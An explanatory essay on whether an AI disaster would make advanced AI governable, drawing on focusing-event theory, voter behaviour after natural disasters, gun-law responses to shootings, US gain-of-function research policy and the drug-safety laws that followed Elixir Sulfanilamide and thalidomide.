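# Disasters and shocks as triggers for governing a technology, and whether an AI disaster would work the same way

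## How a disaster is supposed to make a technology governable

Governments have often passed their strictest rules for a dangerous technology soon after it hurt people. They tightened drug laws after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects. They signed treaties on nuclear accidents after the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals after scientists found a hole in the ozone layer, and rebuilt airport security after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to follow the same pattern. They think states cannot control advanced AI now but will be able to once a disaster has made the danger plain.

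A governability verdict is a judgement on whether states can bring a technology under effective control. On this verdict, the prospects for control are poor now but good after a disaster, so nearly all of the optimism depends on a disaster making such control possible. If it would not, optimists need another route to effective control.

### Who expects a disaster to help

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published by the London policy institute Chatham House, is the fullest recent statement of this argument. It starts from the politics of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and has no incentive to bind them by treaty when it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept outside inspectors who want access to confidential model weights, the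 numbers that make up a trained model. Middle-sized powers worry about losing access to the technology and have little desire for strict rules. Rapid progress on global rules therefore "may only become politically feasible when the costs of inaction become too great". A crisis could raise those costs. AI failures might spread through financial markets and freeze them, autonomous weapons might cross a red line, or a model might fail in a way that reveals how little control people had over it. Leaders would then decide faster, and the parties that normally block agreements would lose some of their power to do so.

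One claim is that a crisis is close to necessary for binding global rules. Another is that a crisis could be enough if governments and companies have prepared for it. Wilkinson and colleagues concede that past crises "have not reliably produced good governance". Their three detailed cases are the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. Because all three are crises, they can show what crises lead to, but not that a crisis is necessary.

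Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work on neural networks, told the *Guardian* in November 2026 that "we'll see Chernobyl" that year or the next (reported in Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*). He described an AI-powered attack on power generation that causes a massive brownout and takes down the financial system or the grid for an extended period, which would not necessarily involve a nuclear accident. He thought humanity could recover from it and that it "may be enough to make people really pay attention". He said world leaders other than Donald Trump would "sit up and take notice".

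In the remarks that Landymore quotes, Hinton forecast attention, not regulation. He does want regulation, and he has called for it without waiting for a blackout. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in October he had already joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. That same month, IBTimes UK's *Geoffrey Hinton Says Trump Knows 'Almost Nothing' About AI* (2026) covered his criticism of Trump's opposition to government safeguards. Two weeks after the *Guardian* interview, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) placed him among those who want to slow development down quickly. Kennedy also wrote, paraphrasing rather than quoting, that Hinton and others do not want AI to start improving itself without sufficient regulations in place. Hinton's forecast therefore supports the first link in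 the chain, from disaster to attention, but the later links need other support.

### Shocks, focusing events and warning shots

Writers on this subject use several overlapping terms, and some of their disagreements are really about the words.

Shock is the broadest term. It means a sudden event or discovery that changes what the public and officials believe about a risk, whether or not anyone was harmed. The ozone hole was a shock in this sense, although the public learned of it through measurements.

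A focusing event is narrower. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in a 1984 book on how issues reach the government's agenda. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his description of a "crisis or disaster that comes along to call attention to the problem". He also included powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland, a co-author of that paper, has spent much of his career narrowing the definition, and Birkland (2018) called Kingdon's version too broad. Under Birkland's 1997 definition, a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm, or reveals possible future harm, to a particular place or community, and officials and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. He built the definition for events with a clear date, and in *After Disaster* he applied it to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear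 accidents.

Not every disaster counts as a focusing event. Commentators routinely applied the term to COVID-19, which killed more than two million people in little over a year. DeLeo and colleagues disagreed, because the pandemic unfolded slowly, experts had expected something like it, and it struck everywhere. Harm from AI that built up over months in many countries would be ruled out for the same reasons. A failure inside an AI company might be too, since the company would learn of it well before officials or the public did. But when cases of a disease mount fast enough, as they did with swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014, the effect on politicians comes close to that of a sudden disaster.

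People in AI safety often use the term "warning shot", but they disagree about what it means. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a page from a research group that studies the future of AI, collects the competing definitions. One, from the discussion site Effective Altruism Forum, defines a warning shot as a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of human extinction by making people worry about another catastrophe. Other writers use the term for any event that increases concern about such a risk, even if it hurts nobody. Others use it as a synonym for "fire alarm", which Eliezer Yudkowsky uses to mean something that makes it common knowledge that action is needed and socially acceptable.

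Two people could agree on the facts of past disasters and still disagree about whether warning shots work, depending on which definition they use. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. AI Impacts rates the harm as too small to measure, yet the accident reinforced a tightening of safety rules that was already under way. It clearly counts as a warning shot under the loose definition but not under the strict one. Even Chernobyl was not a global catastrophe. The only event on AI Impacts' list that did serious harm worldwide is COVID-19, which may have escaped from a laboratory. In that case the list records some efforts to ban risky virus research but no significant change in policy.

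The most useful definition of a warning shot lies between the extremes. It is an AI event that falls short of the worst outcome but makes people take that outcome seriously. This definition sets no minimum level of harm. It does include the reaction, so warning shots change minds by definition, and the open question is which events will turn out to be warning shots. Birkland faced the same problem and wrote of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much effect an event will have.

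### From the event to the law

Kingdon's account of how laws come about builds on the "garbage can" model of organisations, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen proposed in 1972. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) recounts that in this model an organisation contains "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". Kingdon turned this into three streams that run separately through a political system. The problem stream holds the issues that compete for officials' attention. The solution stream, which Kingdon called the policy stream, holds the proposals that experts, officials and campaigners have worked out, often years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of who holds power, what interest groups want and what politicians take the national mood to be.

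The streams usually do not meet. When they do, a policy window opens, a short period in which a law that was politically impossible can pass. Policy entrepreneurs, the people or groups who have kept a proposal ready, then push for it. *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, from Maricopa Community Colleges, quotes Kingdon as saying that entrepreneurs who miss the window must "bide their time until the next opportunity comes along".

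A disaster directly affects only the problem stream. Everything else needed to govern the technology must already be in place or arrive quickly.

A disaster first has to attract attention. Most attract some, but it is hard to attract enough for long enough. DeLeo and colleagues report that many disasters don't prompt the kind of mobilisation that changes a policy agenda, and that single events tend not to open a window for policy change. Repeated events that expose the same problem are more likely to open one.

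People then have to change their minds about the risk, not just notice the event. A city's residents can talk about a bridge collapse for weeks and still think bridges are safe.

The next step is attribution, when the public and officials reach a conclusion about what caused the disaster. A sudden event grips people, but it also lets the officials responsible say that nobody could have foreseen it, which shifts the blame from human failure to chance. People can also blame the wrong cause. Britain's outbreak of mad cow disease in the 1990s spread because farmers fed cattle on meat-and-bone meal, and it had nothing to do with genetic engineering. AI Impacts nevertheless lists it among the events that led to Europe's long freeze on genetically modified crops, while rating the outbreak's relevance to those crops as low.

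Next, legislators need a proposal they can pass. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill shows how much it helps to have one ready. The tanker struck a reef in Alaska in 1989 and spilled about ten million gallons of crude oil. The source of the oil was clear, and Congress had already spent years debating and drafting oil-spill legislation without passing it. In 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which, among other things, phased in double hulls for tankers.

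Political conditions can still be unfavorable. School shootings in the United States seldom lead to new policy, despite enormous attention and many proposals. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on such a divisive issue, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem to crowd out the other's. More attention can therefore make the deadlock worse.

The last step is the vote. Even a new law may prove little, because many of the laws legislators pass after a disaster only give existing programmes more money, without any assessment of whether those programmes work.

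A disaster can be unlikely to lead to law even when each of the six steps along the way is likely to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has an 80 per cent chance of success once the one before it has succeeded. The chance of getting from disaster to law is then 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent. At 90 per cent a step, it is about 53 per cent. In practice the steps vary more than this. Kingdon argued that they need not come in order, and the step of producing a proposal is nearly certain if one has already existed for ten years.

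### Why governments wait

Governments could act on a foreseeable danger before it causes a disaster, but they seldom do, partly because voters do not reward them for acting early.

The best-known evidence comes from American floods, storms and droughts. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal spending with votes in some 3,100 US counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control, and tested whether the president's party gained votes in counties where each kind of spending had risen. The model controlled for lasting differences between counties, the national mood in each election year, disaster damage and how the county had voted last time.

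Healy and Malhotra found that raising relief spending from $1 to $10 a person won the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in a county, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no effect on the vote that they could distinguish from zero. Yet preparedness was much better value for the public. They estimated that a dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle and about $15 over its lifetime. These are averages, and the next dollar would probably do less, because governments tend to pick the most urgent projects first. Still, between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent nearly sixteen times as much on relief as on preparedness, an average of $3.05 billion a year compared with $195 million.

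The data do not support the explanation that voters have short memories. Relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief spread over three years, and voters ignored even preparedness projects that began and finished within one presidential term. Voters rewarded money paid directly to individuals, but not relief that went to communities as a whole, such as funds for clearing debris. If the pattern carries over to AI, it is discouraging for policy, because a rule that stops a dangerous model from causing harm pays nobody directly, and voters do not see the harm it prevents.

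Another of their results is less noticed but bears more directly on the claim under test. When disaster damage in a county rose, relief spending there rose too, but preparedness spending did not measurably change.

In January 2005, experts described the flood risk in California's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb", but little happened. Later that year, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, two thousand miles away. In 2006, 64 per cent of California's voters approved a measure with $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control, and its supporters cited the hurricane on the ballot. This is a very clear example of the hoped-for mechanism, in which a disaster prompts spending to prevent a known but neglected danger. In New Orleans itself, concern about flooding faded. In late 2006, 30 per cent of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding.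 By mid-2008, only 2 per cent called flood protection their top concern. The two questions differ, so the true fall was smaller than it looks, and some repairs had presumably been made by then. Healy and Malhotra nonetheless read it as a sign that even Katrina raised the salience of preparedness only temporarily.

The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 paper by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, argues that voters want preparedness funding more than legislators suppose. Even Healy and Malhotra found some evidence of this, though they call it only suggestive. In the late 1990s the federal government gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for highly visible local preparedness schemes, and the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 per cent better in those counties than elsewhere. Perhaps voters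 would reward prevention if they could see it. But legislators who believe that voters do not care will wait just as long to act, even if they are wrong.

Governments have further reasons to delay acting on AI. Building levees costs taxpayers money, whereas limits on frontier AI cost powerful companies money and, many officials believe, would make the country lose its lead over rivals. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend $527 billion on capital investment in 2026, and compare it with the €1 billion that the European Union allocated for implementing and enforcing its AI Act. A government that acts early faces opposition immediately, for a benefit that voters may never notice.

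### Why a first accident can move opinion so far

There is good reason to think AI might be more like Katrina than an ordinary flood. People have little experience of AI disasters, and people who know little can learn a lot from a single event. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, makes this precise.

People might consider two technologies equally dangerous, believing that each has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious accident at any one site in any one year. For the familiar technology, this estimate comes from a long record of 10 accidents in 1,000 years of operation across all sites. For the unfamiliar one, it is a guess, which people trust only as much as they would trust a record of 10 years. The guess is therefore equivalent to a hypothetical record of a tenth of an accident in 10 years.

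If one accident happens in the next year of operation, the usual simple model changes the estimated yearly accident rate from *a* / *n* to (*a* + 1) / (*n* + 1), where *a* is the number of accidents in the previous *n* years. A year without an accident would change it to *a* / (*n* + 1).

| | Estimate before | After an accident in the next year | After ten quiet years instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar technology (10 in 1,000) | 1% | 1.1% | 0.99% |
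| Unfamiliar technology (0.1 in 10) | 1% | 10% | 0.5% |

The same accident barely changes one estimate and multiplies the other by ten. This follows from how little people knew to begin with, and it can happen without anyone panicking or reasoning badly.

The last column gives less reason to hope that a disaster will alert people to a technology's risks, because quiet years reassure them faster about a new technology than about an old one. If the disaster is slow to come, the public may by then think the technology safer than it did at the start. A series of small accidents also weakens the effect of a later one. Suppose the unfamiliar technology has five accidents in its first twenty years. The estimate by then is 17 per cent, and a sixth accident the following year raises it only to about 20. Doubt about the cause also reduces the effect. If people see at most an even chance that the technology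 caused the first accident, their estimate rises to about 5.5 per cent instead of 10.

The example also concerns only how often accidents happen. People would learn a great deal about AI and power grids from Hinton's blackout. Whether they would learn anything about losing control of a far more capable system depends on what they take the blackout to be an example of. An estimate that one accident can push from 1 per cent to 10 may be badly wrong at either figure. A first disaster has political force because people know little about the risk, and for the same reason they are more likely to misjudge what they should fear.

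Anyone who counts on a disaster to make AI governable has three questions to answer. How often, if ever, does such an event change policy? Do the new rules have good fit, meaning that they address both the failure that caused the disaster and the larger risk it revealed? And does all this happen in time? The disaster has to come while control is still possible. There is then a response lag, the wait until the rules work in practice and not only on paper, during which companies can go on building more capable models.

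## How often disasters change policy

People remember thalidomide and Chernobyl partly because reform followed, and few could name a disaster that led to no reform. A list of famous cases would therefore show reform after nearly every disaster, even if the true rate were one in twenty. A fair estimate has to start with disasters chosen without regard to whether reform followed, or with places that suffered them to different degrees, and then look at what governments did.

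### Natural hazards in 85 countries

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) is one of the broadest counts of this kind. The team of political scientists and earth scientists at Uppsala University tested what they call the disaster-reform hypothesis, that severe or repeated disasters push governments into better policy.

Their measure of policy came from the Hyogo Framework for Action, a 2005 United Nations agreement on reducing the damage from natural hazards. In four rounds between 2007 and 2015, governments rated their own progress on 22 activities, in areas such as early warning and preparedness, from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement). The team averaged each country's scores for 2007–2011 and for 2011–2015, then subtracted the first average from the second, so a country that went from 3 to 3.5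 scored 0.5.

For the disasters of 2007–2011, the researchers divided each country's number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses by that country's long-run averages, so a result above 1 meant a worse period than usual. They did this because the hypothesis is about exceptional events, and a flood that is routine in one country can be extraordinary in another.

About three-quarters of the countries reported progress and about a fifth reported going backwards. The average gain was roughly 0.2 points. But countries with unusually bad disasters did no better than the rest. On all four measures, the correlation between disasters and progress was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. The result held after adjusting for national income, starting scores and hazard type, and with baselines of 10, 20 or 40 years instead of 30.

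Results varied widely between countries. Chile's economic losses were about five and a half times its 30-year average, and its score rose by 0.85, one of the largest gains in the data. Japan's losses, which included the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, were 3.4 times its average, but its score did not change. Swaziland's score rose the most, by 1.55, after a period in which disasters affected fewer people than usual.

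Some countries reform after a disaster, but the size of the disaster does little to predict which ones. Progress is also common overall. If three-quarters of countries improve anyway, seven or eight out of ten countries that suffered a catastrophe should improve even if the catastrophe made no difference. A historian who looked only at those ten would see many apparent successes.

The scores are the obvious weakness. Officials graded their own work, and after a disaster they might grade more harshly even as policy improved, which would hide a real effect. Nohrstedt and colleagues reply that countries had little reason to cheat, since nobody rewarded or punished them for their scores. They also checked the scores of Swaziland and Chile, two of the biggest improvers. That check could reveal exaggerated progress, but not reforms in other countries that the scores left out. For example, the scale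 did not cover nuclear regulation, so Japan's zero leaves out whatever Japan did about reactors after Fukushima.

Every country in the sample had at least one recorded disaster, so the study also compares bad periods with worse ones, rather than with periods that had no disasters. The threshold for recording an event was low, at ten deaths or a hundred people affected. Australia counts as hard hit because floods and storms killed 21 people there, nearly three times its average. Few people who hope for a warning shot from AI are thinking of events this small. Averaging over several years could also hide the effect of a single spectacular event.

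An AI disaster could change policy more than these figures imply. People would learn more from a first accident with a new technology than from another flood, and governments would have more dramatic options than they do with earthquakes, which they cannot ban. But AI rules could also face more industry lobbying, since there is no earthquake industry to oppose preparedness, although property developers may resist stricter building rules. The findings of Nohrstedt and colleagues weaken the presumption that a bad enough AI disaster will change policy, though they do not show that it would fail to.

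### Who is in power when it happens

Gun policy in the United States is closer to AI policy in one respect, because it involves an industry and an organised fight over whether to regulate it. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), by Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin, compared what state legislatures did after a mass shooting in their state with what they did in states and years without one.

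Legislators introduced more gun bills after a shooting, but the effect on enacted laws depended on which party controlled the legislature. Republican legislatures passed more laws that loosened gun restrictions, while shootings had no statistically significant effect on the laws that Democratic legislatures passed.

Shootings sometimes lead to laws that are the opposite of what gun-control campaigners wanted, rather than to the talk and deadlock that people usually complain about. One side concludes from a shooting that there are too many guns, and the other that too few of the victims were armed. Similarly, a government that blamed an AI-powered cyberattack on a foreign rival could respond by restricting AI, or by paying its own companies to build stronger systems faster.

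*Policy Shock* (2017), a comparative volume edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, covers industries that resemble AI more closely. Its ten case studies examine how industrialised democracies responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The responses ranged from measures that disguised inaction to tighter standards, greater transparency and the reorganisation of whole agencies. Because the cases start from the crisis rather than the reform, the book avoids the worst of the selection problem, but ten chosen cases cannot show how often crises change policy. Its main practical suggestion is that governments set up permanent expert bodies to investigate the causes of crises, so that they have a trusted account of what went wrong before political positions become fixed.

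### COVID-19 and the research that might have caused it

The gain-of-function experiments that worry people make pathogens more dangerous, for instance by helping a virus spread more easily. Defenders say this research helps the world prepare for pandemics, while critics say it could start one. As with AI, skilled people are deliberately creating something risky because they expect benefits from it.

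The argument over gain-of-function research is older than COVID-19. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* traces it to early 2012, when US officials asked a panel of scientific advisers whether researchers should publish two papers on altering a lethal bird flu virus in ways that might let it spread among humans. The panel voted in favor of publishing both.

US government laboratories had a series of safety lapses in the summer of 2014. In June, dozens of employees at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to anthrax. On July 1, six vials of smallpox virus were found in an unsecured storage room at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. News then broke that the CDC had accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus. About 20 people, most of them academics, happened to be meeting that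 month in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to press for tighter control of risky experiments. One of them later told Undark that a "huge luck element" had brought them publicity. A few months later, the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza and certain coronaviruses.

None of those accidents started an outbreak, but their source was undisputed and campaigners were ready. The pause lasted until 2017, when the government replaced it with case-by-case review by an anonymous committee, which could be very slow. One team applied for NIH funding in February 2022 and learned in July 2024 that the committee had rejected its proposal, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

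Many experts acknowledged that COVID-19 might have come from a laboratory accident in Wuhan, though its origin remained in dispute. The US government took much longer to respond than it had in 2014. In late 2021 a Republican senator introduced a bill to restrict risky pathogen research, and Florida passed a law in 2023, but the federal government did not issue a new policy until May 2024, due to take effect a year later. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the pandemic and concern about US-funded work in Wuhan spurred the new policy, which would put more experiments through special review but was narrower than a proposal from the year before.

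### Soares's argument

In 2022, before any of the new federal rules existed, Nate Soares drew a grim lesson for AI from this history. Soares was then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In early 2021 he had urged people in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, to do all they could to make governments sensible about biological risks. He saw this effort as a rehearsal for AI.

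He reasoned that the biological problem ought to be much easier to coordinate on than AI. By his account, only a handful of researchers wanted to do the dangerous experiments, and public money often paid for them. The world had also just lost trillions of dollars and millions of lives to a pandemic. Yet as far as he could see, the effort to change policy had achieved next to nothing. There was no global ban on gain-of-function research, and the US government was still funding it. With AI, the commercial pressure to continue is enormous, and the case for expecting catastrophe is more abstract. If governments could not agree to ban gain-of-function research after COVID-19, he argued, they would not manage to coordinate on AI after a warning shot.

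Soares considered the reply that reformers were too junior, and that sensible advisers would have more influence by the time AI became dangerous. He had some sympathy for it, but thought that people who relied on it should explain why such advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than they had been in 2021.

Several readers objected that he was drawing too broad a conclusion from one case. Governments are large and uneven, and can do a difficult thing well while failing at an easier one. They had acted forcefully after September 11, fixed the Y2K computer bug before it did much harm, helped to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War, and paid for asteroid tracking. One reader suggested looking at features that make a response likely, such as sudden harm, a personal effect on decision-makers and an existing workable option. The harm from an AI disaster might be more sudden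 than that from a slow pandemic of uncertain origin.

A defender of Soares replied that these successes missed the point, because if controlling AI is harder than anything governments have ever done, matching their best past performance is not enough. That reply is fair if one accepts the premise, but the argument then depends mainly on how hard AI is to control, and the pandemic adds little to it.

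Others disputed the facts. A reader in Britain had concluded from the pandemic that policy was easy to influence and that too few people were trying. Another asked what the supposedly valiant effort had consisted of, since nobody had listed any campaigns or even policy papers. A third said that campaigners elsewhere expect major legislation to take six to ten years, with many failures on the way, so 2022 was too early to give up. A warning shot might also persuade AI companies to slow down even if no government acted.

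One reader asked Soares whether he would change his estimate if the government restricted gain-of-function research within the next year. The government did not do so, but less than three years later the president signed an order to stop funding the research.

### The order of May 2025

On May 5, 2025, Donald Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It called for an immediate end to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries of concern, or wherever oversight was inadequate, and for a suspension of other federally funded work of this kind until a new policy was ready. The order cited the pandemic, warning that risky research might spread "even after COVID-19 revealed the risk of such practices".

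Trump's order came the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, and it directed officials to revise or replace that policy. Institutions had already prepared for the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

NIH acted quickly on the suspension. On June 18, it gave institutions until June 30 to review their research and report any dangerous projects (Elliott, 2025). The permanent rules took far longer, and officials missed the order's main deadlines.

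| What the order required | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A new screening framework for synthetic DNA and RNA | August 3, 2025 | Still no clear sign of it in June 2026; a policy existed by November 2026 |
| A replacement for the 2024 policy on risky pathogen research | September 2, 2025 | Issued July 20, 2026 |
| A strategy for research without federal funding, plus a proposal for any law needed | November 1, 2025 | In July 2026 the government was still referring further action to a working group |

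Companies sell made-to-order genetic material, and DNA screening is meant to stop them from selling someone the parts of a dangerous pathogen. In June 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff wrote to the White House science office that more than 400 days had passed and it was unclear whether a new framework existed. He asked for an answer by July 17 (Ossoff 2026). By November, the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* was advising organisations to prepare for the new policy's purchasing deadlines, which had not yet arrived.

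The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced the 2024 policy, is stricter than its predecessors. It applies to any biological agent, whereas earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens and subjected risky projects to extra review. It prohibits federal funding for research that is likely to produce one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or bringing back an extinct one, if the research could also have serious consequences for society. A new independent body reviews projects that might fall into this category. Violators can lose their current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

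It is less clear whether the policy targets the right experiments. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report, says that about half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It also quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, as saying that the policy is meant to chill all research on infectious disease. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for tighter control since 2014, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" in practice. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

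The system had also not started to work as planned by the autumn of 2026. In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that the flagged projects would stay on hold until agencies had issued detailed guidance and set up the review body. The body was due by October 18 and the guidance by November 17, though another passage of the policy allows agencies until mid-January 2027. There was no public sign of either by early December. In effect, nearly seven years after the pandemic began, the United States had an emergency freeze and a written policy but no working process for telling a dangerous experiment from a useful one.

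Congress has done less. The Risky Research Review Act would create an independent board with the power to block federal funding for risky experiments. A Senate committee approved the bill in 2024. It did so again in July 2025, by 11 votes to 2, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025). By June 2026 the full Senate had still not voted on it. Without a statute, a later president can undo the whole policy as easily as Trump undid the last one.

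### What the order does to the argument

Soares's claim that reformers had achieved next to nothing is out of date. The country that had paid for much of this research now refuses to fund its most dangerous forms, citing the pandemic as one reason. Administrations of both parties tightened the rules, but the change of party determined which rules survived and caused a delay of more than a year. The reader who advised waiting six to ten years seems to have been about right.

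The July 2026 policy takes away a good part of the case for pessimism about AI but adds only a little to the case for optimism. Soares was asking for governments to coordinate on a ban, and the policy only "encourages global cessation" of the research. His argument also relied on comparing an easy problem with a hard one. Failure at an easy problem is strong evidence of failure at a harder one, but success at the easy problem is much weaker evidence of success at the harder one.

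The US government's policy on gain-of-function research works by withholding federal money, a method that would have little effect on the largest AI developers because they raise their money from investors and customers. Undark reports that perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do the worrying kind of gain-of-function research, and that NIH has historically funded the few in the United States. The government could therefore stop most of it at home by declining to pay. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research by American organisations would require a new law. A private company that takes no federal money can still do these experiments without violating the policy, and most frontier AI developers are private companies.

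## Two drug disasters and the laws that followed

Withholding federal money does little to restrain private companies, but American drug law does restrain them. A company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator, has approved it. The two laws that did most to establish this rule, in 1938 and 1962, each came soon after a disaster. These cases illustrate how a disaster leads to reform when a senator already has a bill before Congress, but we can't use them to estimate how often disasters lead to reform, because both are famous partly for the laws that followed.

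Carpenter and Sin write in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) that scholars commonly observe that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. In the "tragedy narrative" they describe, a dramatic event exposes the dangers of an unregulated market, and public outcry pushes politicians to act. This narrative explains the pressure on Congress, but not where the text of the law comes from. Much of the text of the 1938 and 1962 laws had been written before the disasters, to address other problems.

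### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the act of 1938

Under a 1906 law, officials could not stop a company from selling a deadly drug if it met its stated strength and its label was accurate. David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft a replacement, recounts in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that Senator Royal Copeland introduced the bill in June 1933 and that it spent five years in Congress. Drug makers fought the government's power to seize a product in many places at once. Apple growers feared stricter limits on traces of insecticide. Publishers feared for their advertising revenue, and the Federal Trade Commission, which policed false advertising, lobbied hard to keep that job. The public knew almost nothing about the bill. As far as Cavers could find, the *New York Times* put it on the front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

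In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee shipped Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a new drug for bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and the company had checked the mixture only for appearance, flavor and fragrance. Akst, in *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* (2013), counts 105 deaths, 34 of them children. The FDA sent out almost its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. It could legally seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which had to contain alcohol, and this one did not.

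Cavers thought the disaster could well have happened even if Congress had already passed any of the earlier versions of Copeland's bill. Those versions would have let officials seize a dangerous drug only once it was on sale. The drafters had kept to this approach, and Cavers believed a broad licensing system would have been politically impossible.

After the deaths, Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman each introduced a proposal on new drugs, and a version of Chapman's went into the main bill. A company now had to send the government information on a new drug's safety tests, ingredients and manufacturing methods before selling it. The company could start selling after 60 days unless officials objected or took more time. Opponents had been stripping provisions out of the bill for four years, but the bill now gained a strong one that directly addressed the failure that had killed people.

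The deaths had much less effect on the rest of the bill. In early 1938 Congress left drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, as makers of patent medicines had wanted. On June 1 the House passed the bill with a procedure, favored by the apple growers, that would have let any one of more than 80 district courts block a regulation nationwide. Reformers weakened the procedure before the final vote but could not remove it.

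The FDA's *Part II*, a page of its official history, credits the public outcry with reshaping the drug provisions and pushing the whole bill through Congress. The first effect is easy to document, because the new-drug clause did not exist before the deaths. It is harder to show that the law would have failed without them. Both chambers had passed versions of the bill by June 1936, more than a year before anyone took the elixir, and Cavers saw little reason at any stage to doubt that some law would pass.

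Officials could exempt drugs from the new clause if qualified experts were using them in experiments. In practice, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy, companies could distribute an unapproved drug freely to such experts as long as they labelled it as experimental. Thalidomide reached American patients this way.

### Thalidomide abroad and in the United States

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and the drug was soon on sale in 46 countries. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, a medical history, describes how the drug was advertised as completely safe and how doctors were given free samples they could pass on to women with morning sickness. Thalidomide caused birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, often missing or shortened arms and legs.

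Doctors took years to find the cause. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, an article from Arizona State University, describes how the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz found it. Lenz first sent questionnaires to the parents and doctors of affected children, and the replies showed that about a fifth of the mothers had taken thalidomide. When he asked the parents about the drug by name, half reported using it. He told the company of his suspicion in November 1961, and it withdrew the drug later that month.

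The William S. Merrell Company had applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. In recollections published by the FDA, Frances Kelsey said she got the application because she was the newest reviewer and her supervisors expected no trouble from a sleeping pill. The law gave her 60 days to review it. She and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, all found gaps in the application and told Merrell, and they found more when it sent further information. Kelsey complained that many of the reports from doctors were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. In early 1961 she came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about painful nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for some time. She wanted to know what a drug that could do that to an adult within months might do to a fetus. Merrell had studied its use only in late pregnancy.

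The news of missing limbs from Germany surprised Kelsey. She had withheld approval because nobody had shown that the drug was safe. The FDA identifies the new-drug law of 1938 as her authority for doing so, which means that the law passed after the first disaster helped to limit the second.

Even so, the United States only narrowly avoided approving the drug. Merrell had agreed to print warnings about pregnancy and nerve damage on the label, but had not quite satisfied the reviewers when the reports of birth defects arrived. Helen Taussig, an American heart specialist who investigated the defects in Europe, was convinced that the American system would have let the drug through.

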